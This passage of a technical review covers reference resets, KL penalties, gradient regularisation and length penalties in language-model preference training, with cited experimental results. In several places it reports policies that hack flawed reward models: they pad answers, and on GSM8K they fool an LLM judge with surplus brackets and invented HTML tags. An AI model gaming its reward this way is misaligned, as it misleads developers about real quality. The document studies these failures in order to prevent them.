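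Training consisted of eight successive runs. Validation scores fell towards the end of the first, and extending it caused a sharp drop on competitive programming problems. The second run used the same settings after a hard reset, and the scores improved again. This suggests that the reset helped, although clearing the optimiser may have helped as much as moving the reference. Later runs also added data, changed the reward or sampled more answers per prompt, so they provide little evidence about resets alone. The finished model scored 13.9% higher on coding and 54.8% higher on logic puzzles than the original. Part of the gain on puzzles probably came from learning to put answers inside the required tags, which the original model had failed to do even on simple arithmetic.

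A program that checks answers usually leaves less to exploit than a reward model does, so drifting from the original model is less dangerous. *Scaling Up RL* provides good evidence that a fixed reference can hold back a policy when the reward is reliable, but it doesn't show that resets are safe when the reward is unreliable.

### The coverage argument

A second reason for stalling has to do with how often the policy produces its best answers. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure this as the average, over prompts, of 1/π(best answers|x), which is the number of samples needed on average to see a best answer. They call it response coverage, and lower values are better. (It is a different quantity from the coverage in the guarantee for χPO.)

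Training can make coverage worse while the average reward rises. Suppose a policy gives a good answer with reward 0.9 in 70% of cases, the best answer with reward 1 in 10%, and a useless answer with reward 0 in the remaining 20%. The average reward is 0.73. In the simplest form of policy-gradient training, the push on each answer is its probability times its lead over the average:

Good answer: 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.73) = 0.119

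Best answer: 0.1 × (1 − 0.73) = 0.027

The policy learns the good answer faster than the best one because it samples the good answer more often. Since all the probabilities must add up to one, a small step toward the good answer makes the best answer slightly rarer, even though the average reward goes up.

Huang and colleagues prove that this can fail badly, using a case with one prompt. The original model needs at most six samples on average to produce the best answer, so best-of-n sampling from it would find that answer within a few attempts. In training, however, the best answer's probability becomes exponentially small in 1/√ε before the policy gets within ε of the best possible reward, and the number of steps needed to get there grows exponentially in 1/√ε. Cutting ε to a quarter of its value roughly squares the number of steps.

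A KL penalty towards the original model does not prevent this, whatever its strength. To let the policy get within ε of the best reward, the penalty's weight β has to be about as small as ε. A penalty that weak pulls the policy back only after the probability of the best answer has fallen almost to zero.

With resets, β can stay large because each round needs only a modest improvement. If training solves each round's optimisation problem exactly, the policy after t rounds falls short of the best reward by at most β · log(C)/t, where C is the original model's coverage. For example, 18 rounds are enough to come within 0.1 of the best reward when C is 6 and β is 1. The best answers also become more common in every round.

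Real training solves each round only approximately, and Huang and colleagues show that a similar bound holds if the errors are small enough. For most prompts, the policy then gives a best answer at least half as often as the original model did. To meet this condition with C at 6 and 25 rounds, each round must end within about a millionth of a nat of its exact solution. Practitioners often take only one to four gradient steps on each batch of answers, which is very far from solving a round. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so looser training may still work.

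The full guarantees, which account for the number of samples and training steps, apply mostly to a simplified policy that adjusts weights on fixed features. The theory also treats an answer as a single unit rather than a sequence of tokens.

The larger difficulty for preference training is that the theory has only one reward, so the "best answer" is whichever answer scores highest. In the worked example, that was the exploitative one. With a faulty reward model, the theorem implies that resets help the policy reach the exploit efficiently. The theorem therefore supports resets when the score is trustworthy, but has no bearing on whether a policy can gain true quality from an untrustworthy score.

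### Trust-region DPO

Tests of resets on preference data began with DPO. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, move the reference model while DPO works through a fixed set of comparisons. They call the method trust-region DPO and update the reference in one of two ways:

Soft update, at every step: π_ref ← α·π + (1 − α)·π_ref

Hard update, every τ steps: π_ref ← π

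The soft update averages the two models' weights, so α at 0 gives ordinary DPO. The hard update is a reference reset.

Gorbatovski and colleagues start from the shape of the DPO loss. Training increases the policy's margin on a pair, which is β times the change, relative to the reference model, in the log-odds of the preferred answer against the rejected one. The pair's influence on training is proportional to σ(−margin), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.018 when the margin reaches 4, where the loss is almost flat. In practice, DPO often makes both answers in a pair less likely, which moves probability to answers that appear in no comparison. The researchers suggest that the flat loss makes this hard to reverse. Moving the reference to the current policy resets the margin to zero and restores the pair's initial influence. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to answers outside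 the data, while both kinds of reference update made such answers less likely.

They then trained Pythia models on Reddit summaries and had GPT-4 compare 500 outputs from each version with those of ordinary DPO. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the results depended heavily on how fast the reference model was updated. With hard updates every 512 steps, it won 47.4% of comparisons and lost 42.0%, with the rest tied. With updates every 64 steps, it won 30.4% and lost 59.6%. With soft updates, it won narrowly at an α of 0.6 but lost 75.4% of comparisons at 0.8. The results showed no consistent trend with model size. With hard updates every 512 steps, the 6.9-billion-parameter model won by 8.4 percentage points, and the 12-billion-parameter model lost by 3.6.

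The gains were larger for Llama 3 8B, trained as a general assistant. Starting from a version trained only to imitate good answers, ordinary DPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 18.2% on AlpacaEval 2, while soft updates reached 27.3% and hard updates 27.7%. These runs used α at 0.8 and updates every 32 steps, settings close to those that had failed badly on summaries, so a developer can't carry the update speed over between tasks. Starting from the released chat version of Llama 3, hard updates raised the raw win rate from 37.9% to 47.2%, but most of that improvement disappears after correcting for answer length, with the length-controlled rate rising only from 40.3% to 42.8%. The figures for ordinary DPO come from an earlier paper whose set-up Gorbatovski and colleagues copied.

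They also varied β on a dialogue task and compared models at equal distances from the starting policy. Close to that policy, GPT-4 rated the quality of all the methods similarly. Further away, ordinary DPO's ratings fell sooner, and lowering its β did not bring them up to those of the moving reference. Under the β/k formula, a moving reference should act much like a lower β. Since the results differed, something about the route the policy takes during training must matter as well.

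### Resets with an unchanged reward model

Ackermann and colleagues ran the most direct comparison for reinforcement learning on preferences, again using the task of summarising Reddit posts. The gold scorer was Skywork-Reward, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, which labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries. They trained a smaller reward model on those labels and kept it fixed while training policies against it with a variant of GRPO. In the runs with resets, they copied the policy into the reference model every 200 steps.

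β was tuned separately for runs with and without resets. For Pythia 1B, the values tried ranged from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference model and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the policy's summary to the dataset's reference summary.

| Model | Starting policy | DPO | Trust-region DPO | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
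| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia 1B | 17.8 | 45.9 | 45.5 | 62.2 | 78.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6 | 68.0 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 76.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4 | 48.5 | 49.7 | 54.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1 | 71.6 | 73.4 | 82.5 | 82.0 |

Resets added 16 points for each of the two smallest models and 8 for Pythia 2.8B. They made no real difference for Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which was already the best of the models without resets. Pythia 1B with resets also beat Pythia 2.8B without them. Trust-region DPO hardly differed from ordinary DPO here, though Gorbatovski and colleagues reported a stronger result for it on the same kind of task.

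If resets worked only by loosening the penalty, as the explanation in *Scaling Up RL* implies, a lower β should do equally well. Ackermann and colleagues tested this with Pythia 1B. First, they compared a fixed reference at β = 0.06 with resets at β = 0.3, which should match after about five rounds according to the formula. At step 1,200 the proxy rewards were similar, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No constant β they tried with a fixed reference matched the resets. Second, they kept the original reference and lowered β to β/i in round i, so that the best policy in every round was the same as with resets. This did better than a constant β but worse than resets.

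The β/k formula describes only the exact optimum. Policies that stop short of it can have the same proxy reward but differ greatly in quality, because there are many ways to reach that reward.

Their explanation is that reward hacking often means finding a sharp peak in the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer changes its score a lot. Similar answers usually have similar quality, so a sudden jump in score is probably an error. In each round with Pythia 1B, the gradient grew quickly while the reward was rising and shrank after the reward levelled off. During this second phase, the reward also became less sensitive to small random changes in the policy's weights, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. A reset would then start the next round where the reward model is more reliable. Longer rounds gave better results at the same divergence, as this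 account predicts, but they took more training steps.

In these measurements, the gradient and the reward model's errors shrink together, but this doesn't show that one causes the other. The task may also have suited resets. The settings for the preference experiments list an output length of 106 tokens, which leaves little room for padding. If a reward model steadily prefers longer answers, its reward rises gradually with length rather than peaking sharply, and in that case the worked example may be the better guide.

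### Penalising large gradients directly

If resets help by leading the policy away from sharp peaks, developers could aim for that directly. Ackermann and colleagues do so with gradient regularisation, which replaces the KL penalty with a charge on the size of the gradient:

average proxy reward − γ · ‖∇J‖²

Here J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two peaks have equal height, with rewards of −x²/2 and −100x²/2 at a distance x from the top. At x = 0.1, the squared gradient is 0.01 on the first and 100 on the second. Noisy training keeps a policy moving around a peak, so the penalty is much larger on the sharp one.

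Computing the exact effect of this penalty would take a lot of computation, so the method estimates it. It calculates the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, calculates the gradient again and uses the difference between the two. In one set of maths experiments, this lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating answers.

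The first test of the method used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the preferences and judging the results. The second used GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, was given the correct solution to each problem and graded answers from 1 to 5. The table gives win rates for AlpacaFarm and true accuracy for GSM8K, both in per cent, for Qwen 2.5 policies of different sizes.

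| Method | AlpacaFarm, 0.5B | AlpacaFarm, 1.5B | AlpacaFarm, 3B | GSM8K, 0.5B | GSM8K, 1.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 | – | – |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

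On AlpacaFarm, gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty at every model size, but by less than two points for the smaller models. Ackermann and colleagues repeated the experiment twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, with new starting policies and reward models, and gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time. Resets did best in the run with the most accurate reward model, with a win rate of 42.4%, compared with 40.2% for gradient regularisation and 38.5% for the KL penalty. The same judge supplied the preferences and the final verdicts, so a bias in the judge would not show up in these win rates.

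The GSM8K results are more striking because accuracy does not depend on the judge. Without a penalty, the larger policy learned to fool the judge and its accuracy collapsed from 37.5% to 1.9%. The smaller policy's hacks included surplus brackets and invented HTML tags. The KL penalty prevented the collapse, but gradient regularisation gave higher accuracy. The researchers did not tune β for these maths experiments, so a better-chosen KL penalty might narrow the gap.

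With a verifiable reward on the same problems, the KL penalty hurt performance. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy scored 52.1% without a penalty, 44.2% with the KL penalty and 56.2% with gradient regularisation. The reward gave points for correct answers and for following a format, and the policy trained without a penalty focused too much on the format.

Ackermann and colleagues note that their proof assumes that answers vary continuously and that true quality changes gradually between similar answers. But text is discrete, and in maths a tiny change can make a right answer wrong. The proof also covers only errors that produce sharp peaks. If the reward model gives wrongly high scores across a broad region, gradient regularisation could steer the policy there, and a small gradient would then wrongly suggest safety. They did not see this happen, but it seems worth looking for in reward models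 that consistently overrate long or confident answers.

### Moving the reference and correcting the reward together

These DPO and GRPO experiments kept the same comparisons or reward model after every reset, so they tested a moving reference where the β/k formula predicts the most danger. The NVIDIA team changed the reward between runs only by adding a penalty for answers that failed to end properly, after the policy began repeating its answers without stopping. The answers then became somewhat shorter. This penalty resembles the negative score in the worked example, which pushes an exploit back out of the policy.

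In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) changed both the preference reward model and the reference between rounds of PPO. They corrected the reward model for the shift in the policy's answers and measured KL divergence from the previous round's policy. Tuning β in ordinary PPO raised the gold score, but it did not reach the combined method's best score or match its gold score at the same divergence. That comparison can't separate the benefits of the two changes, so they also ran a version that moved the reference but kept the first reward model. Here too, running more PPO updates before each correction of the reward model gave a better final reward.

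## How length penalties work

A length penalty targets one known exploit, padding, and lets the policy change in other ways, whereas a KL penalty limits all drift, including changes that help the reader. Developers can apply a length penalty at several points in a round. The best point depends on whether the preference for length comes from the comparison data, the reward model or the DPO loss itself.

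### Why preference training lengthens answers

The bias towards longer answers in preference data is often small. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) trained policies with DPO on two sets of human comparisons. In conversations with an assistant, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. For Reddit summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. Yet the trained policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

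Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, observed the same amplification in reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-7B policies with PPO on three tasks: general questions where people judged the answers (WebGPT), technical questions where upvotes decided the preferred answer (Stack), and conversations where a model deliberately wrote one good and one bad answer (RLCD).

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
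| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting policy, PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Same, with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

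To separate the effect of length from other improvements, "A Long Way to Go" sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, almost none of the reward gain remained within bins. More of it remained on Stack, but possibly only because the starting policy's answers were already near the length limit and could not grow much longer.

For the last row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that peaks at a target length. The resulting policies did about as well as those trained against a real reward model. The judges were simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting policy gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the policy trained on the length formula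 averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. When trained without a KL penalty, the policy averaged 167 tokens and won 53%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with extra description.

Reward models seem to turn a slight bias towards longer answers into a strong one by learning from a small set of easy pairs in which the longer answer won. During training, the gap between the two scores stayed close to zero on most pairs. Where the gap was large, the reward model had usually favoured the longer answer, even when that was the wrong choice.

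Singhal and colleagues then removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every difference in length. This worked well on Stack, where the new policy's answers averaged 148 tokens and beat the ordinary PPO policy's answers in 57% of comparisons. But on RLCD the reward's correlation with length was still 0.62, and on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely above chance.

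Those reward models date from 2023, and the direction of length bias is no longer predictable. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports significant length bias in every reward model tested, but several of the newer ones penalise long answers and can score a concise wrong answer above a correct one. Adding a length penalty to such a model would worsen its bias.

DPO's loss is a further source of bias because its implicit reward, β · log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], is a sum over the tokens of the answer. If β is 0.1 and training makes every token in a 300-token preferred answer and a 100-token rejected answer 1% more likely, their implicit rewards rise by about 0.3 and 0.1. The margin between them grows by about 0.2, although the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) argues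 that DPO therefore overrates long preferred answers and learns too little from short, good ones.

Developers could easily miss this length bias if they checked only the training comparisons, where Park and colleagues found little or no correlation between length and the implicit reward. But length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the implicit reward on answers that the trained policies wrote.

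### Subtracting length from the reward

The simplest length penalty subtracts α|y| from the reward r(x, y), where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and α is the penalty per token. Under a KL penalty with weight β, the best policy keeps its usual form with this lower reward, so each extra token multiplies an answer's odds by exp(−α/β). With α at 0.001 and β at 0.1, 100 extra tokens cut the odds to 37% of what they would otherwise be, and the longer answer would need a reward 0.1 points higher to offset this.

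If a reward model adds b points per token regardless of quality, setting the per-token penalty α equal to b cancels the bias exactly. A smaller α leaves some of the bias, and a larger one creates a preference for short answers. In practice, b varies between prompts and changes as the policy's answers change, so a constant α can cancel the bias only on average.

Singhal and colleagues added (1 − |y|/N) · s to the reward, where |y| is the answer's length, N is a maximum length and s is a running average of the rewards' standard deviation. On RLCD, this shortened answers from 94 tokens to 72, but they won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward did not rise during training, and stricter penalties generally made this worse.

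*ODIN* compares several controls and reports better results with a constant α. The researchers trained Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on human comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset. GPT-4 then judged the policies' answers to 300 open-ended prompts against the starting model's. Because GPT-4 tends to rate long answers higher, the researchers compared the best scores each control achieved at the same average length.

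By this standard, a tighter PPO limit on each update gained about 2.5 points, where a point is a 1% lead in wins over losses. Capping the reward helped at some thresholds, but a very low cap could stop the policy from learning. The length penalty also improved on the uncontrolled runs. A larger KL weight had lowered both win rates and length. The controls interfered with each other, and the researchers found no simple rule for tuning them together.

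### A length margin in the DPO loss

DPO has no separate reward from which to subtract anything. Park and colleagues therefore put the penalty into the objective behind the loss, replacing r(x, y) with r(x, y) − α|y|. Solving for the reward, as in ordinary DPO, then gives

r(x, y) = β · log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + α|y| + β · log Z(x)

In the difference between two answers' rewards, the Z term cancels as before, but the length terms remain:

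m = β log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)] + α(|y⁺| − |y⁻|)

Loss = −log σ(m)

A pair's weight in the gradient is still proportional to σ(−m), and before training has changed the policy, only the length term in m is nonzero. With α at 0.02, a preferred answer that is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one gives m = 2 and a weight of 0.12. If it is 100 tokens shorter, m is −2 and the weight is 0.88, so the policy learns about seven times as strongly from that pair. Without the margin, both pairs would have a weight of 0.5.

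The formula treats α|y| as part of what the judges rewarded, so setting α to 0.02 assumes a strong length bias, in which 100 extra tokens would by themselves win 88% of comparisons. If judges choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time when they differ by 100 tokens, an α of about 0.004 is enough to cancel the bias. A value of 0.02 would then teach the policy to prefer short answers.

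Park and colleagues tested the length margin on Pythia 2.8B, using GPT-4 to compare 256 outputs from each policy with the preferred answers in the data. At the same β, the margin made answers much shorter without significantly changing the win rate. The margin's advantage was clearer when policies gave answers of equal length. Ordinary DPO with β at 0.5 kept answers fairly short, but policies with a much lower β and a length margin matched that length and had win rates nearly 20% higher on conversations and 15% higher on summaries. These policies had also moved further from the reference model, so the high β had apparently suppressed useful changes as well as extra length.

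The margin also changed the course of training. On conversations, ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the starting policy's. After that, only length and KL divergence increased. With α at 0.1, the win rate kept improving over two full passes, and the final policy beat ordinary DPO with answers little more than half as long and less than 40% of the divergence. The result is more convincing because GPT-4's preference for longer answers should have worked against it. However, the experiments covered only one model size.

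However, the margin did not remove the bias from the implicit reward on the policy's own answers. That bias matters when the implicit reward is used to label new comparisons, as in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024). There, the winning answers in the first new batch were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. Subtracting a length term with α = 0.023 before choosing the winners changed the average difference to −21 characters.

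### Averaging over tokens

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, remove length from the arithmetic of the loss by dividing each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens:

Loss = −log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺|x) − (β/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

The constant γ is the minimum lead the preferred answer should have over the rejected one. Because SimPO averages the score over tokens, length alone can't raise it, and long answers no longer dominate the gradient. SimPO also drops the reference model. Meng and colleagues found that the policy still stayed reasonably close to its starting point, which they credit partly to a small learning rate, but they acknowledge that nothing in the loss guarantees this.

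They trained four starting models and compared SimPO with ordinary DPO and with Park and colleagues' length margin. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Starting model | DPO | DPO with length margin | SimPO | SimPO without averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B, base | 15.1 | 17.4 | 21.5 | 11.9 |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 26.8 | 27.3 | 32.1 | 19.1 |
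| Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2 | 17.6 | 22.0 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 40.3 | 41.1 | 44.7 | – |

Without averaging, the policy wrote long, repetitive text and did worse than DPO. Adding the length margin to DPO helped little, but the comparison may be unfair to the margin because the smallest α that Meng and colleagues list is 0.05, while Park and colleagues had used 0.005 and 0.01 for most of their runs on conversations. At an α of 0.05, a winner 100 tokens longer than the loser starts with a weight below 0.01.

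Averaging doesn't guarantee short answers. In three of the four settings, SimPO's answers on AlpacaEval 2 were longer than DPO's, by up to 26%. Averaging corrects the loss but leaves the comparisons unchanged, so if judges chose an answer because it was long, the policy still learns from that choice.

Developers can also average the log-ratio over tokens while keeping the reference model. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, describes DPO with this average and a β of 5. Because averaging divides by the answer's length, this is equivalent to standard DPO with the usual β of 0.1 for a 50-token answer (5/50) and with a β of 0.01 for a 500-token answer (5/500).

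### Separating length inside the reward model

*ODIN* corrects the reward model instead of the policy's objective. The reward model produces two scores from the same internal representation, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to the human comparisons, while pushing the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's towards one. A further term keeps the weights that produce the two scores orthogonal, so that they draw on different features. The policy then trains on the quality score alone.

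The quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and its accuracy on held-out comparisons was 69.2%, close to the 70.1% of an ordinary reward model. At almost every answer length, policies trained on the quality score did better than those trained on an ordinary reward with a length penalty and a cap. Eight students rated answers to 60 prompts at each of three lengths, and they also preferred the answers from policies trained on the quality score.

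The reward model still favoured longer answers, even though its scores had almost no correlation with length. It matched people's preferences 82.4% of the time when they had preferred the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had preferred the shorter one. The second figure was up from 39.3% for the ordinary reward model but still worse than guessing. One possible reason is that the correlation was measured during training across batches containing many different prompts, while a policy exploits differences between answers to the same prompt. Removing length from the score also leaves the reward model's other biases in place, and Lamparth and colleagues warn that training may then exploit those instead.

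### When extra length is useful

Suppose someone asks how to descale a kettle. A 60-token answer recommends vinegar. One 150-token answer also gives the right amount and says to rinse the kettle afterwards, while another only repeats the advice in different words. With α at 0.002 per token, a flat penalty subtracts 0.18 points more from each long answer than from the short one. If the extra instructions add 0.15 points to the reward model's score, the policy learns to leave them out. Lowering α would preserve them here but might let padding increase the reward on other prompts.

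A conditional penalty tries to avoid this by applying only once an answer has met some standard of quality. That is easiest when a program can check the result. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), the penalty applies only to successful attempts at a task, so a failed attempt gains nothing by being short. The penalty is zero for any turn of up to 2,000 tokens and rises gradually after that, with the total capped at 0.3 points. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) also gives wrong answers no benefit for being short. It compares the length of each correct answer with the average for correct answers to the same question, and its penalty is designed to be strongest on easy questions.

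Open-ended answers have no such pass mark. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, make the penalty depend on the reward by multiplying instead of subtracting. Their method, GR3, works with GRPO's groups of sampled answers:

adjusted reward = r(x, y) · 1/(1 + α · |y|/average length in the group)

They set α at 0.33. In a group that averages 200 tokens, this multiplies the reward of a 100-token answer by 0.86 and that of a 300-token answer by 0.67. If both answers start with a reward of 0.9, the shorter one leads by 0.17 points after the penalty, but if both start with 0.1, it leads by only 0.02. The policy therefore gains little from a short, bad answer. Using the group's average also allows longer answers on prompts that need them.

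Li and colleagues choose the largest α at which training almost never discourages an answer of average length with the highest reward in its group. When α was much higher, at 1.0, answers became far shorter but improved little over the starting model's.

They then trained Qwen3 models with reasoning mode off, using a conventional reward model and prompts from a public set of human comparisons. The table gives benchmark scores, with average token counts in brackets.

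| Model and benchmark | Starting policy | Plain GRPO | GR3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |
| Qwen3-8B, AlpacaEval | 50.2 (778) | 53.5 (1,670) | 55.8 (765) |
| Qwen3-4B, Arena-Hard | 66.6 (1,139) | 85.8 (2,374) | 85.9 (1,377) |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1 (737) | 33.9 (1,993) | 44.1 (859) |

On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, plain GRPO doubled the length of the 8B model's answers. GR3 scored slightly higher while barely lengthening them, so most of the added length was unnecessary. During training, answers kept growing under plain GRPO but grew and then shrank under GR3.

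Li and colleagues also tried subtracting a length penalty, and at every strength the policy shortened its answers rapidly while the task reward suffered. This result is worse than *ODIN*'s, possibly in part because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When the answers are nearly equal in quality, that deviation is small, so even a slight length penalty dominates. Multiplying the reward by a length factor doesn't fully avoid this problem, because if every answer in a group has the same positive reward, length alone determines which ones GRPO favours. GR3 discards groups in which every answer earns the highest reward.

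*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that adjusting rewards for length can also harm answers that receive no adjustment. Suppose three answers have rewards of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.70. The average is 0.76, so training encourages the second answer. If the first answer then gets a bonus of 0.09 for being short, the average rises to 0.79 and training discourages the second. When Weng and colleagues applied GR3 to stored groups of answers, it reversed 11.73% of these decisions with graded rewards, but only 0.30% when they converted the same rewards to pass or fail.

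Their alternative first uses quality alone to select which answers to encourage. It then gives a bonus to those that are shorter than the average encouraged answer in the group, and leaves all other answers unchanged. The bonus is larger when the encouraged answers are of similar quality and smaller when one is clearly better. A good answer can therefore receive more encouragement for being short, but a bad answer isn't encouraged for being short, and a good answer isn't discouraged for being long.

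They compared the methods at settings that made answers about 30% shorter than training on quality alone did. Averaged over three benchmarks, Qwen3-4B scored 20.46 before training, 32.04 after training on quality alone, 32.28 with their method and 29.20 with GR3. The larger GLM-4.7-Flash scored 60.30 after training on quality alone, 60.03 with their method and 55.14 with GR3.

GR3 looks much worse here than in Li and colleagues' experiments, probably because the task was harder. In their Arena-Hard test, plain GRPO had doubled the length of outputs, and GR3 only had to prevent that growth. In Weng and colleagues' test, which counted the model's reasoning towards length, training on quality alone made Qwen3-4B's outputs just 11% longer. Shortening them by 30% required making them much shorter than the starting policy's outputs, which presumably had less padding to remove.

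Weng and colleagues' safeguard also depends on how accurately the reward model scores answers. If the reward model scores padded answers too highly, training encourages them, and the bonus only favours the shorter ones. The bonus can't correct other errors in the reward either. GLM-4.7-Flash scored 53.00 on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, before training, 40.11 after training on quality alone, and 39.00 after training with the length bonus.

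## Response length over several rounds of training

Most tests of length penalties cover a single round of training, but a small bias towards length can compound over several rounds. Six projects published in 2024 and 2025 show how this works in practice, all of them repeating DPO on new answers from the current policy. Unless stated otherwise, the lengths below are average characters per answer on the AlpacaEval instructions.

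### Growth without a control

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) provides an early record of uncontrolled growth in response length. The policy, Llama 2 70B, also acted as the judge. It first learned to imitate good answers and gradings. It then wrote four answers to each prompt and graded each one three times on a scale of 0 to 5. DPO trained it to prefer the answer with the highest average grade over the one with the lowest, and the new policy wrote and graded the answers for the next round. Average answer length rose from 1,092 characters before the first DPO round to 1,552 after it (an increase of 42%) and 2,552 after the second (a further 64%).

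The grading instructions reserved the fifth point for answers "without extraneous information", but responses still grew longer. The judge's agreement with human rankings, the usual measure of a judge's quality, rose from 78.7% to 81.7% of pairs. However, those rankings covered answers written by people, so they could not reveal a bias towards the policy's own long answers.

The raw win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9% to 20.4% over the same two rounds. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may explain part of this, and AlpacaEval did not yet have a length correction. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, the researchers preferred the later versions more often. Some of the gain therefore probably reflects better answers, although people can also favour long ones.

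### Adding a length margin after the first round

In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran three rounds of training with and without the DPO length margin, which makes the policy learn less from pairs in which the longer answer won. They started from OpenChat 3.5, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, and used the same reward model, Starling-RM-34B, throughout. The first round used the two top-ranked answers to each prompt in Nectar, a public preference dataset. Later rounds used pairs of the policy's own answers. Each round started from the previous round's policy and also used it as the reference model.

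Leading models wrote about 2,000 characters per answer on AlpacaEval, so the researchers let length grow freely in the first round. They set the margin's coefficient, α, to 0.02 per token for the other two rounds. The table also includes accuracy on GSM8K maths problems, and all figures except length are percentages.

| Policy | Average characters | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | GSM8K |
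| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting policy | 1,376 | 17.7 | 12.4 | 72.0 |
| After round 1 | 2,058 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 73.7 |
| After round 2 | 1,938 | 42.1 | 41.7 | 66.4 |
| After round 3 | 2,045 | 50.5 | 50.3 | 65.8 |
| After round 3, no length margin | about 5,600 | 45.5 | 57.6 | – |

The win rates in the last row come from the paper's table of results. The paper's text gives a length-controlled win rate of 12% for that run, which is probably a mistake for the 12-point difference between 57.6% and 45.5%.

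With the length-penalty margin, responses stayed near 2,000 characters while the length-controlled win rate rose by 21 points. The policy trained without it had a higher raw win rate, but its responses grew to almost three times the length of the GPT-4 baseline's. A developer who looked only at raw win rate would have picked that policy.

Even the unpenalised policy had a much higher length-controlled win rate than it had after the first round, which suggests that the extra rounds did more than make its answers longer. That estimate is less reliable than the others, however, because when nearly all of a policy's answers are far longer than the baseline's, few comparisons at similar lengths are available for estimating the length correction.

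The margin restrained the growth in the policy's answers, but the reward model still favoured longer ones. When Liu and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt from the finished policy and kept the one that Starling scored highest, the average length rose from 2,045 to 2,340 characters. Answers would probably have started growing again in a fourth round without the margin.

### Losses despite stable length

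Accuracy on GSM8K, whose problems have known answers, fell by almost eight points between the first and third rounds, and nearly all of the drop came in the second round. During that round, the proxy reward, measured as the average Starling score of the policy's answers, rose from −5.28 to −4.31. Accuracy therefore fell while the proxy reward rose, even though length was under control.

The cause is unclear because the second round introduced both the length margin and training on the policy's own answers. A length penalty could plausibly hurt maths by discouraging written-out steps, but the exam results include no run without the penalty for comparison. Yuan and colleagues' policy, which was trained without a length penalty, also lost accuracy on GSM8K, falling from 60.3% to 57.7% over two rounds.

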